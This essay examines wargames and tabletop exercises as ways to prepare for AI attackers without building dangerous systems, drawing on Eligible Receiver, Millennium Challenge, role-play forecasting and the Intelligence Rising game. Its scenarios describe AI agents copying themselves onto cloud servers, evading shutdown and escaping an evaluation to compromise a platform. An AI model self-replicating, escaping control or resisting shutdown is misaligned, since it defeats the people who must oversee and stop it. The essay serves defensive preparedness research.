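# Wargames and tabletop exercises as low-hazard substitutes for simulating AI attackers

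## Why people stand in for AI attackers, and how such exercises work

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions and those decisions affect what happens next. A tabletop exercise is a discussion, usually a few hours long, in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, without acting on any real system. The two overlap, since players' choices change the story in some tabletop exercises. According to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), wargames took shape in Prussia in the late eighteenth century as a way to teach military strategy, and people in business, medicine and politics later adopted the method.

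In recent years researchers and governments have begun using wargames and tabletop exercises to work out how to prepare for an attack by an AI system. Such a system is called an AI attacker if it attacks on its own account, while a criminal or state that attacks with AI's help is called an AI-enabled attacker. In the exercises, a written script, dice rolls, a person or a language model plays the attacker, so nobody has to build or release a dangerous system.

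### The argument for a described attack

Defenders who stop a weak attack learn little about how they would fare against a strong one. Properly testing a country's readiness for a capable AI attacker therefore seems to require an attacker about as capable as the one people fear. But building that attacker creates the danger itself, because it could escape or someone could steal it. Something made for a test that could do harm outside it, such as an attacking agent, malicious code or a detailed attack plan, is called a dangerous artifact. CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had got onto the internet and compromised Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers.

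Safety researchers sometimes study a danger by building a small version of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "model organisms", simplified AI systems with a deliberate flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Researchers use them to check whether their safety methods detect the flaw. This works when a small model can have the flaw. It is harder to do for general attacking ability, because a simplified attacker is safe largely to the extent that it lacks the abilities the test requires.

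The case for substituting a description runs as follows:

1. A test of a defence needs an attack about as demanding as the one the defenders fear.
2. Building a real attacker that capable creates a dangerous artifact.
3. Part of the defence consists of decisions by people and organisations, who learn of an attack through its effects: power cuts, intelligence reports, telephone calls from companies.
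4. A writer can describe those effects well enough without possessing anything that could cause them.
5. So a described attack can put the same decisions to the same people, and this part of the defence needs no dangerous artifact for its test.

The premise about decisions covers much of what a government does in a crisis, including establishing who has authority to act, attributing the attack, ordering a shutdown, coordinating with companies and telling the public. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, take the case of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They argue that imagining this much is enough to work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model, none of which depends on how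 the model got out.

Their claim is about analysis at a desk, though. They ran no exercise and rated government capabilities against written scenarios themselves (13 capabilities out of a list of 65, each rated at most twice). An exercise adds a group of people who have to reach the decision together and may find that they disagree. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. One issue that dominated all three was when such attacks become a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. Working malware would not have helped the officials answer that question. However, a tabletop exercise only records what people say they would do, and an official who orders a shutdown in one risks nothing by doing so.

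The weakest premise is the one about description, because whoever writes the scenario has to imagine the attack's effects and may fall well short of what a capable AI would do. Governments have prepared for the wrong scenario before. Mengesha and colleagues recall that pandemic influenza topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate the asymptomatic transmission that defined COVID-19. They propose that planners choose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and write a scenario for every combination, which gives eight scenarios for each class of threat. This guards against writing many similar scenarios, as happened when 12 of the 15 National Planning Scenarios of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) concerned terrorism, but it does not protect against an effect that nobody on the team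 thought of.

Tabletop exercises cannot test technical defences, because these respond to an attack's mechanism. A facilitator who announces that a malicious-code filter has failed learns nothing about what the filter would catch. Testing such defences requires a real attack. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of proposals for protecting AI systems against hidden backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends that the US government fund expert teams to attack the systems of frontier AI companies. For attacks on the machine learning itself, it recommends using isolated computing clusters, replica training pipelines and representative saved copies of models, because an attack on a real training run could permanently corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. It acknowledges that this sacrifices some realism for safety, and leaves open whether the test infrastructure is realistic enough.

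Many defences have an institutional side and a technical side. In planning the emergency shutdown of a data centre, for example, people around a table can settle who may order it, on what evidence, and who telephones the operator. Engineers need access to the equipment to determine whether the shutdown reaches every copy of a model. Practical exercises can cover some of what lies between the two. In what FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* classes as operations-based exercises, the emergency is simulated, but staff actually open communications, follow the procedure and mobilise people. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for technical practice, allow more detailed testing of the technical side. Tabletop exercises are much lighter than cyber ranges, as Borchers (2026) points out in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, and they also suit people in less technical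 jobs, who often hold the authority in a crisis.

### One turn of an exercise

In an invented example, the facilitator, who runs the exercise, opens by reading out the scenario. It is a Tuesday morning next spring. An AI agent that a delivery company uses to plan its routes has copied itself onto a cloud provider's servers. Pumps at a water company have begun to switch themselves off. Nobody knows yet whether the two events are linked.

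The five players are the director of the water company, the cloud provider's head of security, an official from the national cyber agency, a minister and the minister's press officer. Each has a sheet with the role's aims and perhaps a fact that the others don't have. The head of security, for example, knows that the copies are running under a paying customer's account.

Twenty minutes into the exercise, the facilitator hands out new information. A second water company has the same fault, and a newspaper is asking whether the water is safe to drink. In the more advanced kind of tabletop exercise that FEMA describes, organisers write such messages beforehand and may deliver them as simulated phone calls or on videotape.

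Now the players talk and then commit to moves. The official from the cyber agency wants the provider to cut off the account. The head of security asks under what legal power, and nobody can name one. After fifteen minutes the minister gives the order anyway, the provider complies, and the water company switches to manual pumping. In the games that Avin and colleagues ran, this stage had a set sequence of negotiation, private actions and public actions, so a player could promise one thing and do another.

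The next step is adjudication, which means deciding whether a move succeeds and what follows from it, for example whether the cut-off stopped the agent. In a small exercise the facilitator usually rules alone. Larger ones may use a "white cell", one or more people whose only role is to adjudicate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) recommends a white cell where players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. If the ruling is that the copies at this provider are gone but one survives elsewhere, the facilitator announces whatever the players could plausibly see of this, and the next turn begins.

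In a debrief after the last turn, the facilitator reveals the hidden facts, and the players say what surprised them and which rulings they thought were wrong. Avin and colleagues consider this stage crucial, partly because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. The debrief is also the time to separate what the exercise found from what its organisers put in. In the example, the players lost fifteen minutes because none of them knew of a legal power to cut off a customer, and that result would hold even if every technical detail of the scenario were wrong. But the facilitator invented the survival of one copy, so it is not a finding about AI.

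### Length and purpose

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort wargames by how much time they take to prepare and play. A decision game is the shortest, at one or two hours. Participants receive a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their reasoning, often with no adjudication at all, because their answers have no effect on the story. Tabletop exercises take longer to prepare and to play, and usually a single facilitator can adjudicate. Full-scale wargames last for days, sometimes more than a week, after months or even a year or more of planning, and they need note-takers, several facilitators and a staffed white cell. They give the most detailed picture of how organisations interact, at a price that few sponsors can pay often. (FEMA uses "full-scale exercise" for something else, a practical exercise in which several agencies may send real people and equipment to a site.)

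The boundaries between types of exercise are loose in practice. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, *Infinite Potential*) ran what they called tabletop exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation, but these were as short as decision games. Each took two hours, with ten to sixteen participants and no preparation. RAND designed them this way so that it could repeat a scenario with many different audiences.

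Sponsors also want different things from a game. In her 2020 dissertation the wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels distinguished four kinds of game that can inform policy, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. Each would make something different of the water company's trouble:

- **System exploration** draws out how experts think a problem works and how it might develop. The players might map every organisation that an agent loose on rented servers would affect.
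- **Alternative conditions** compares decisions across changed circumstances. The organisers might run the morning once with the culprit known and once without.
- **Innovation** looks for options outside current practice, such as a standing agreement under which cloud providers cut off an account within minutes.
- **Evaluation** judges the players' actions against a standard, for example the national plan for cyber emergencies.

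Only evaluation tests a defence in the ordinary sense, and it requires a plan to measure the players against. For attacks by AI systems, that plan is often missing. Participants in RAND's exercises thought that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Without a plan, an exercise mostly helps to discover what a defence would have to contain. Smith and colleagues set out to do roughly this by collecting the issues on which participants' judgements depended, and the capabilities and ready-made plans that participants wished they had.

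Sponsors who ask broad questions tend to come away with areas for further analysis, while focused questions more often yield specific hypotheses, according to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford that is building an open archive of wargames, says wargames are valuable for explaining how and why players reached an outcome, but do not predict what will happen in a real conflict.

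### Four ways to represent the attacker

The ruling on the surviving copy could have come about in four ways. The organisers write a scripted attacker's moves in advance, and the facilitator reads them out. Dice or a game rule determines a rule-based attacker's moves. During the exercise, a person chooses a role-played attacker's moves, and a language model chooses a model-played attacker's moves.

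| Attacker | What follows the order to cut off the account | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The next card has one copy surviving, whatever the players ordered | Authority, attribution, coordination, public communication | Whether a better order would have worked |
| Rule-based | The facilitator rolls a die; on a one or a two, no copy survives | Whether a plan copes with both good and bad luck | How an attacker with a purpose would respond |
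| Role-played | A person in another room decides where the agent had already gone | Reactions to deception, bargaining and an opponent who exploits gaps | Speed, scale and methods beyond that person's reach |
| Model-played | A language model receives the order and picks the agent's next step | Reactions to an adaptive opponent, potentially over many runs | Whether the feared system would choose as this model does |

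Scripted exercises make it easier to compare groups because each group faces much the same events. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, four groups responded to a nearly identical sequence. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Any differences between the groups were therefore probably due to the people. But the second turn came regardless of what players had advised in the first. *AgentBnB* (2025), which presents a software-based alternative for cybersecurity training, lists rigidity and little room for improvisation among the usual faults of traditional tabletop exercises.

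Rules let players succeed or fail without anyone having to guess at an AI's reasoning. In one version of their game, Avin and colleagues had players roll one die for each unit of "talent" assigned to an AI research project to see whether it succeeded. Assigning more talent improved the odds but didn't guarantee success. The odds are the designer's guess, so a run of lucky rolls isn't evidence about real AI systems.

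A human red team, meaning the people assigned to attack or to think and act as the opponent, can deliberately look for the defenders' weak points and attack them. The game designer Volko Ruhnke defends the use of human players in general on the ground that "humans tend to make good simulators of humans". When the opponent is an AI system, this defence applies only to the players who represent people, such as a minister. The person playing the AI has no first-hand knowledge of what it would be like to run as a thousand copies at once.

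On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives, with an AI agent called Red Kraken as the attacker. The agent had been trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, and the exercise simulated a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Each side spread tokens over ten possible targets, such as ports, freight rail and logistics software, and won a move by having three more tokens on a target than its opponent. Red Kraken first concentrated its tokens on West Coast ports. When the Americans defended the main transport nodes in the next move, it kept attacking the ports and began attacking the logistics software and IT services they had left exposed.

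CSIS concluded that an adaptive agent made the game more realistic, and a fixed script could not have produced the shift of targets. The evidence is still thin, because the published account describes a single session and does not compare the agent with a human expert in the same role. Red Kraken also represented a government, so the exercise concerned an AI-enabled attacker rather than an AI system with aims of its own. A model that plays Beijing well may be a poor guide to how such a system would behave.

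The tokens also let an agent attack a target labelled "ports" by placing counters on it, without having to write down how to disable a port. Role-played and model-played exercises are low-hazard only while the moves stay about that abstract. If the organisers ask a skilled red team or a capable model for the working steps of an attack, the answer may itself be dangerous.

### Assumed success

In one common design, the exercise starts after the attack has succeeded, and the players deal only with the response, not with how the attack was carried out. Robot Insurgency, for example, opens with 26 people dead in Los Angeles after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and the players must advise the President on what to do next.

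Assuming that the attack succeeds has advantages for studying institutions. The organisers do not have to work out, let alone publish, how an AI could carry it out, and the players cannot spend their two hours arguing about whether it could. Every group reaches the hard decisions, including groups that would have insisted that the attack would fail.

The drawback is that the designers also decide how bad things are. Many of RAND's participants said that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI agent might be nearly impossible once it had spread as far as it had in the scenario. The designers stipulated that spread, so these remarks are evidence of what experienced officials and analysts feel the government lacks, not of how likely an AI system is to get that far. To learn whether an earlier warning or a quicker shutdown would have kept the attack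 small, a designer has to make it possible for the attack to fail, which requires dice, a person or a model in the attacker's role.

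## Human-played opponents before AI: Eligible Receiver, Millennium Challenge and role-play forecasting

The US military put people in the attacker's role long before anyone proposed exercises against AI systems, and the records of two such exercises are now partly public. In Eligible Receiver 97, government hackers attacked real military networks. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a retired general commanding a simulated enemy sank much of an American fleet. The organisers then restored most of the fleet and later took away his authority to make decisions. Around the same time, Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, was measuring how well role-players predict people's decisions in real conflicts.

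### Eligible Receiver 97

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the Eligible Receiver exercises to test how the Department of Defense plans for and handles crises. *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, a declassified set of Department of Defense briefing slides, describes the exercise of 9–13 June 1997 as the first large one about an attack on information systems. The National Security Council, the FBI, the CIA and several civilian departments took part alongside the military commands, because the organisers also wanted to see whether the different parts of government could respond together.

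The red team came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. As Martelle recounts in *Eligible Receiver 97* (2018), its members played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted to change US policy towards those countries. They used off-the-shelf equipment and hacking tools that anyone could find on the internet.

The organisers simulated the effects of strikes on power and telephone systems in cities such as Chicago and Los Angeles, based on their assessment of weaknesses in the actual systems. The red team actually broke into the department's computers, where it changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted telephone service. Martelle found evidence of a third, physical part of the attack in documents released two decades later. Participants playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea, and the scenario included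 hostages at satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii.

Keith Abernethy, who ran the red team's targeting, said afterwards that the defenders were on the run by the third day and estimated that his side had done only about 30 per cent of what it could have. The department's findings support his account and concern organisation as much as computers. The department had no structure for coordinating the defence of its networks, and national decision-making was too slow for the pace of the attacks. Officials had little means of detecting an intrusion and found it very hard to establish who was behind one. Major General Byron of the Marine Corps noted that it was difficult to tell a crime from a directed attack, a distinction that determined whether law enforcement or the military should respond. Senior officials in RAND's European sessions struggled with a similar question almost thirty years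 later.

Less than eight months after Eligible Receiver, the Department of Defense faced a real attack. In February 1998 intruders got into military computers across the country while US forces were preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and officials could not rule out that a hostile state was responsible. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two sixteen-year-old boys in California. The department concluded that the episode, code-named Solar Sunrise, had confirmed the exercise's findings. The legal questions were still open, there was still no effective warning system, and attacks were as hard to attribute as before.

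Few exercises have been tested against real events as well as Eligible Receiver. NSA professionals had played hostile states with political demands, while the real intruders were teenagers, one of whom explained that they did it "for the power". The defenders had much the same trouble with both. Their failings evidently depended little on who was attacking or why, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to use human attackers to learn about defences against AI systems. However, this is a single case, the attackers were human both times, and the officials who believed the intrusions had confirmed the exercise's findings worked for the department that had run it.

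The exercise also shows how slowly findings turn into defences. By the end of June 1997, the organisers had begun briefing commanders and a presidential commission, and they planned to brief the Secretary of Defense on 3 July, according to the Department of Defense's slides *Eligible Receiver 97-1*. The gaps were still there the following February. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint cyber command, a task force for defending its networks, which eventually became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle credits the exercise with leading directly to the task force, but the task force also came after Solar Sunrise, so it is unclear how much the exercise would have achieved alone.

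The red team used public tools and did not have to build new ones, which kept the hazard of the exercise down. But the team still disturbed working military systems.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002 and cost $250 million. More than 13,500 service members took part, some in the field and others in simulation centres. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the exercise's purpose as assessing "rapid decisive operations", a concept for finishing a war in weeks instead of months. One idea it tested was "operational net assessment", an intelligence picture of the enemy's whole society and armed forces that staff could use to predict the enemy's reactions.

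The scenario was set in 2007. Blue, the American side, faced a rogue commander who held the south of a Middle Eastern country and had terrorist groups working for him. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the commander. He described the exercise in a secret after-action report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), most of which the Pentagon declassified in 2024.

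Van Riper had received a diplomatic note threatening force and a declaration with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Blue's ships were already in the Gulf, and his two attempts to open talks had failed. He decided that war was coming anyway and struck first, with aircraft, missiles and vessels at once. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) reports that his forces used unconventional means, including attacks from commercial ships, and defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes. The news site OODA Loop reports that the fleet he attacked had 16 ships.

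Blue had hints that an attack was coming. Its intelligence summary of 15 July described enemy training that looked like preparation for a simultaneous strike on a major ship, and on 26 July Van Riper rehearsed with about two-thirds of his aircraft and Blue did not react. To make his communications hard to intercept, Van Riper sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal to taxiing aircraft with lights.

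A retired naval officer with thirty years in surface warfare used the simulation's results to assess the damage to each ship. The control group, which ran the exercise, then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It also returned to full operation several ships that the officer had counted as out of action. Van Riper reported that the group had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to continue.

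The organisers then quickly restricted Van Riper's freedom. The rules for the night shift already barred him from starting any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because Blue had too few staff to play around the clock. A revision on 29 July let Blue's ground forces, but not his, start fights at night. On the same day the exercise director began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The control group had some of the remaining Red air defences switch on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. When Blue's planners could not find enough troops to take four disputed islands, the group had the defenders of two surrender. Blue never found Van Riper's character, so from 5 August the organisers scripted his whereabouts each day until Blue's special forces could kill him on the 9th, as planned.

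Van Riper concluded that Blue had not faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy and that the result was settled by 31 July. He thought the exercise might have served as training, but that nobody could credibly cite it as evidence for the new concepts.

The organisers answered Van Riper at a Pentagon press briefing in September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally recruited Van Riper and called him a good warfighter. He defended the exercise mostly on practical grounds. Real paratroopers and ships were moving in step with the simulation, and he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Van Riper had contaminated the landing zones with chemical weapons, real commanders would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the exercise schedule allowed neither. Kernan denied that anyone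 had fixed the outcome in advance, though he regretted having promised "free play".

He also attributed the loss of the fleet to two faults in the exercise. Live ships had to stay in narrow training lanes, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to the same positions, much closer to shore than the Navy would normally keep them. The staff had also switched off part of the simulated ships' automatic defences because the defences had been firing on civilian traffic. Both faults would have increased the losses, and Van Riper's report does not refute either explanation.

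They do not explain why Blue was surprised. Major General Cash, who directed the experiments, could see both sides' plans and watched Blue's staff miss the coming strike. He told reporters that the net assessment, promoted as a tool for seeing and knowing everything, had "obviously" failed. He said Blue's commander did sense what was coming, but from talking to other commanders. So the number of ships sunk is poor evidence about naval warfare, but both sides agree that a headquarters with a new intelligence tool missed an attack being prepared. An unscripted human opponent produced that finding in the first few days, and the organisers kept it even while reversing the losses.

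Some rulings against a surprising attacker correct errors in the simulation. The naval officer took a cruiser off his own list of losses after learning that Blue's missiles in the model could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, which made the result more accurate. The surrender of the islands, however, only kept Blue on schedule, and it prevented anyone from learning whether Blue would have taken them. A control group that needs to continue could record the unaltered result, state what it is changing and why, and treat the rest as a new run. Kernan preferred something like this for pure simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and try again.

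Rulings based on what the enemy "would" do are the hardest to defend. The exercise director first refused Van Riper's chemical weapons because they didn't fit the personality written for his character, though Van Riper thought they plainly did. Staff who worked out the effect of Blue's attacks on his communications assumed that his officers would fall back on mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. The control group accepted that he would act differently from them only after detailed briefings on his couriers and signal lights. These adjudicators were judging a fellow American officer whom they could telephone, and a white cell that rules out an AI attacker's move as out of character has much less to go on.

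### Green's forecasting experiments

Both exercises showed that a human opponent can expose weaknesses, but they could not show whether a role-player tends to choose what the real opponent would choose. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested this on six real conflicts. Participants received descriptions of the conflicts and picked the most likely decisions from lists, and Green compared their forecasts with what had happened. Twenty-one game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice, made 99 forecasts. University students used their unaided judgement. Other students acted out the roles of the people in the conflict, and the decision they reached counted as the forecast. Green later called this method "simulated interaction".

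Five of the six conflicts involved interaction between the parties, and the first row below gives the results for these five from *Role Play Works*. The second row comes from Green (2004), *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, which added three conflicts to the original five. The last row comes from *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a commentary by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania.

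| Source | Conflicts | Game theorists correct | Unaided judgement correct | Role-play correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Role Play Works* | 5 | 28% | 27% (students) | 61% |
| Green (2004) | 8 | 31% (102 forecasts) | 32% (357, students) | 62% (105 forecasts) |
| Armstrong | 5 | not given | 16% (172, experts) | 56% (143 forecasts) |

Role-players were right about twice as often as game theorists, who Armstrong said did no better than chance on the interactive conflicts. But the role-players were still wrong nearly two times in five, so an organiser who treats the ending of a single role-play as a prediction can expect to be misled fairly often, even when every party is human.

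Armstrong thought that the true advantage was probably larger than Green had measured, because the biases in the study's design favoured game theory. Other commentators raised objections in the same journal, and Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that they did not threaten his conclusion. The main weakness is the small number of cases. Armstrong was impressed that more than 1,100 people had taken part, but hundreds of forecasts do not make up for having only eight conflicts. The 2004 study is also only a partial replication, since the same researcher ran it and reused five of the cases. Someone who knows how a dispute ended may also unintentionally slant the role descriptions towards that outcome.

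Later research by Green, Andreas Graefe and Armstrong, cited by Avin and colleagues, helps show what makes role-play forecasting work. Experts and novices alike forecast badly when they were only told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Group decisions came much closer to the real ones when participants took on the roles and dealt with one another. This gives exercise designers a reason to include an opponent with its own aims and the power to respond, instead of asking the defenders to imagine what the enemy is thinking.

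### From human opponents to AI attackers

Avin and colleagues use these results to support role-playing the future of AI. They adopt Armstrong's view that the method works best when the parties are in conflict and large changes are under way, and both conditions hold for AI. The roles in their game are presidents, ministers and company executives, so applying the results to it requires a fairly small extrapolation. Applying them to a game with an AI attacker requires a much larger one, because people made the decisions on every side of the conflicts that Green studied.

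Whether role-play would accurately forecast conflicts with AI attackers depends on why it is accurate for human conflicts. One explanation is that a conflict has too many moves and countermoves for one person to think through, but people can work through them by acting the conflict out. People who only imagined themselves in a role forecast poorly, which supports this explanation. An AI attacker and a government would also react to each other's moves, so if this explanation is right, role-play should help forecast their conflicts too.

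The other explanation is that players fill in from their own lives what the role description leaves out. A student playing a company manager has never run a company but knows what it is like to resent an insult or want to save face, and roughly how much a person can get done in a day. Avin and colleagues cite experiments that give this some support. People forecast differently from the same data depending on the role they were given, and they read the same briefing in a way that favoured their own side. Being given a role apparently triggers ordinary human partisanship. It is unknown whether telling players "you are an AI system that wants to avoid shutdown" triggers anything resembling the real system's behaviour. Green's role-players interacted with each other and were also human like the people they played, so his results do not separate the two effects.

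A human player may act on motives that an AI attacker would not share. Van Riper struck first because he had read an ultimatum, saw the ships gather and preferred to hit before he was hit. Many human commanders would understand that reasoning. An AI system might ignore the ultimatum, have no interest in holding territory, or have copied itself elsewhere weeks before. Designers also cannot properly brief someone to play an AI attacker, because no one with experience of the role is available to interview. Even human roles can be unfamiliar to players. Avin and colleagues found that many of their players had some idea what a US president cares about and can do, but that far fewer knew this about the head of an AI laboratory. For those roles, designers can at least interview someone who has held the job.

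Human players can still reasonably stand in for AI attackers, because much of what an attacker does depends on its situation and little on its psychology. Any attacker trying to keep its access to a network, human or AI, has reason to stay hidden and to go where the defenders are weak. Language models also learn from human writing, so some of their choices may resemble human ones. If the defenders' weak points largely determine the attack, a good human red team will find many of the same openings as an AI would. This argument is stronger for an attacker's broad aims than for details such as how fast the attack moves or how many places it strikes at once.

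Defenders testing their systems therefore learn much more from a human attacker's victory than from a defeat. The NSA team got into military systems with public tools, so an AI attacker with at least the team's abilities could have got in too, even if it thought nothing like the team. The victory must be genuine, though, which rules out the simulated power cuts in Eligible Receiver and makes the number of ships sunk in Millennium Challenge doubtful evidence. When the human attacker loses, the defenders learn only that they can stop that person, who may have missed methods another attacker would try, since, as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, people cannot list the things that would never occur to them.

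Green's method could test whether role-play also predicts the choices of AI agents. A researcher would take recorded incidents in which an AI agent had several options, list those options, and have some people play the agent while others played the defenders. If the players' choices matched the agent's much more often than chance, and more often than the guesses of experts who had only read the description, designers would have grounds for trusting a person in the role. The incidents would have to be ones the players had not heard of, and there would have to be enough of them that the conclusion did not again rest on eight cases.

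## Intelligence Rising: forty-three games in which dice decide what the AI does

No one plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, which avoids the difficulty of briefing a person for that role. Participants play the governments and companies that develop AI, and when a team releases the most advanced kind of system, dice determine whether it is safe. The game therefore tests the institutions that release an AI and hardly tests defence against an AI that attacks. However, several of the things that went wrong in the game, such as stolen models and late regulation, would weaken a defence long before an attack began.

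### From free play to fixed rules

The game goes back to July 2017, when Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge was visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. He, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page acted out a future with AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran free-form versions in which players chose their own roles and the facilitator decided the outcome of almost every action. These games covered many different scenarios, but Avin and colleagues struggled to find patterns in them. In 2019, at a five-day workshop in Oxford, they and several collaborators wrote the first full set of rules. They revised the rules at a second workshop in February 2020 and moved the game online when the pandemic came. In-person games resumed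 in 2022.

The fixed rules provide for four teams: the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that in the free-form games, actors who neither developed nor governed advanced AI had few moves and usually had little effect on the outcome. That may be true of a race to build AI, but the outcome of an attack would depend heavily on power companies, cloud providers and cyber agencies, none of which has a team.

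### One turn

A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. After negotiating, each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players can put into words. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces players to the game, at least one action must be public. In an invented turn set in 2030, the American team announces a law on AI-generated propaganda and secretly spies on Tencent. The Chinese team subsidises chip factories and secretly tries to copy Alphabet's research. Alphabet hires researchers in Europe and lobbies against the propaganda law, while Tencent funds scholarships and strengthens its network defences.

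Each team also assigns its "AI talent", points that represent researchers, data and computing power, to projects on a technology tree. The tree shows which advances a team must make before it can attempt others. In the online version, one branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and another covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New technologies unlock applications that raise a team's scores. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds a point of talent, and "automated propaganda" adds a point of soft power.

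Teams have scores for soft power (persuasion and legislation), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. The facilitator uses these scores to judge policy actions and rolls several six-sided dice. A five or a six counts as a success, so each die has a one-in-three chance. If one success is enough, three dice give a chance of about 70 per cent, or 1 − (2/3)³.

All teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' moves. The facilitator then resolves them together, handling secret ones privately. If the Chinese theft succeeds, Alphabet may not find out until a Chinese system as good as its own appears.

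The teams also share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. It falls when teams act against one another or do nothing about "concerns", the designers' term for the harmful side effects of new AI products.

The slides list these ways for a game to be won or lost:

- A team wins if one of its four scores is three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn.
- A team wins if it safely develops a "transformative" technology, the most advanced kind on the tree.
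- Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero.
- Everyone loses if a team develops a transformative technology with insufficient safety measures.

### The safety roll

The tree's top level leads to radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. This can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a system that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of more specialised systems.

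A team close to this level can prepare by researching safety technologies, which are also on the tree. When it deploys its system, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. The ending typically required a roll even in games where the parties had agreed to slow down until they could verify safety with very high confidence and nobody had broken the agreement.

The AI in Intelligence Rising is thus a very simple rule-based attacker that does nothing except turn out safe or unsafe. If it turns out unsafe, the facilitator narrates a bad ending. Players never have to notice that the system is behaving oddly, work out who has the authority to shut it down, or look for its copies.

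The roll does contain an argument about races, however. When several teams deploy on the final turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. Suppose that each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and that the rolls are independent. One deployment then ends well 80 per cent of the time, two end well 64 per cent of the time and three only 51 per cent. (The 80 per cent is invented, and facilitators differed somewhat in how they settled a system's safety.)

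The rule alone therefore makes a bad ending more likely whenever something adds a deployer, including the theft of a model. Designers who believed that several safe systems could contain an unsafe one would have written a different rule, and races would have looked less dangerous in their games.

### Forty-three games from memory

A 2025 study in *Futures* by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. One or more of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran each game. Most groups had eight to twelve players, in teams of two or three, though conference sessions had 20 to 60 players.

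The data come mainly from the three facilitators' memories. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recounting the main events and rating how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage and agreements between states, but they did this for only 17 games. The facilitator also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

Alexander Saeri, a fourth author who had not run any games, summarised each facilitator's forms to refresh that facilitator's memory. Each facilitator then listed answers to three broad questions, such as which storylines and behaviours kept recurring. Finally, the three facilitators sorted the answers into clusters in a session that Saeri led.

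Writing the lists separately was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. The method also produced few counts. The study describes events as happening in "most games" or "quite a few games" and only occasionally gives a fraction, so a reader cannot work out how many attempted thefts succeeded or how many agreements collapsed. (Forty-three games would permit only rough estimates of such rates anyway.)

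The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and then wrote the study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly.

### Results that come from the rules

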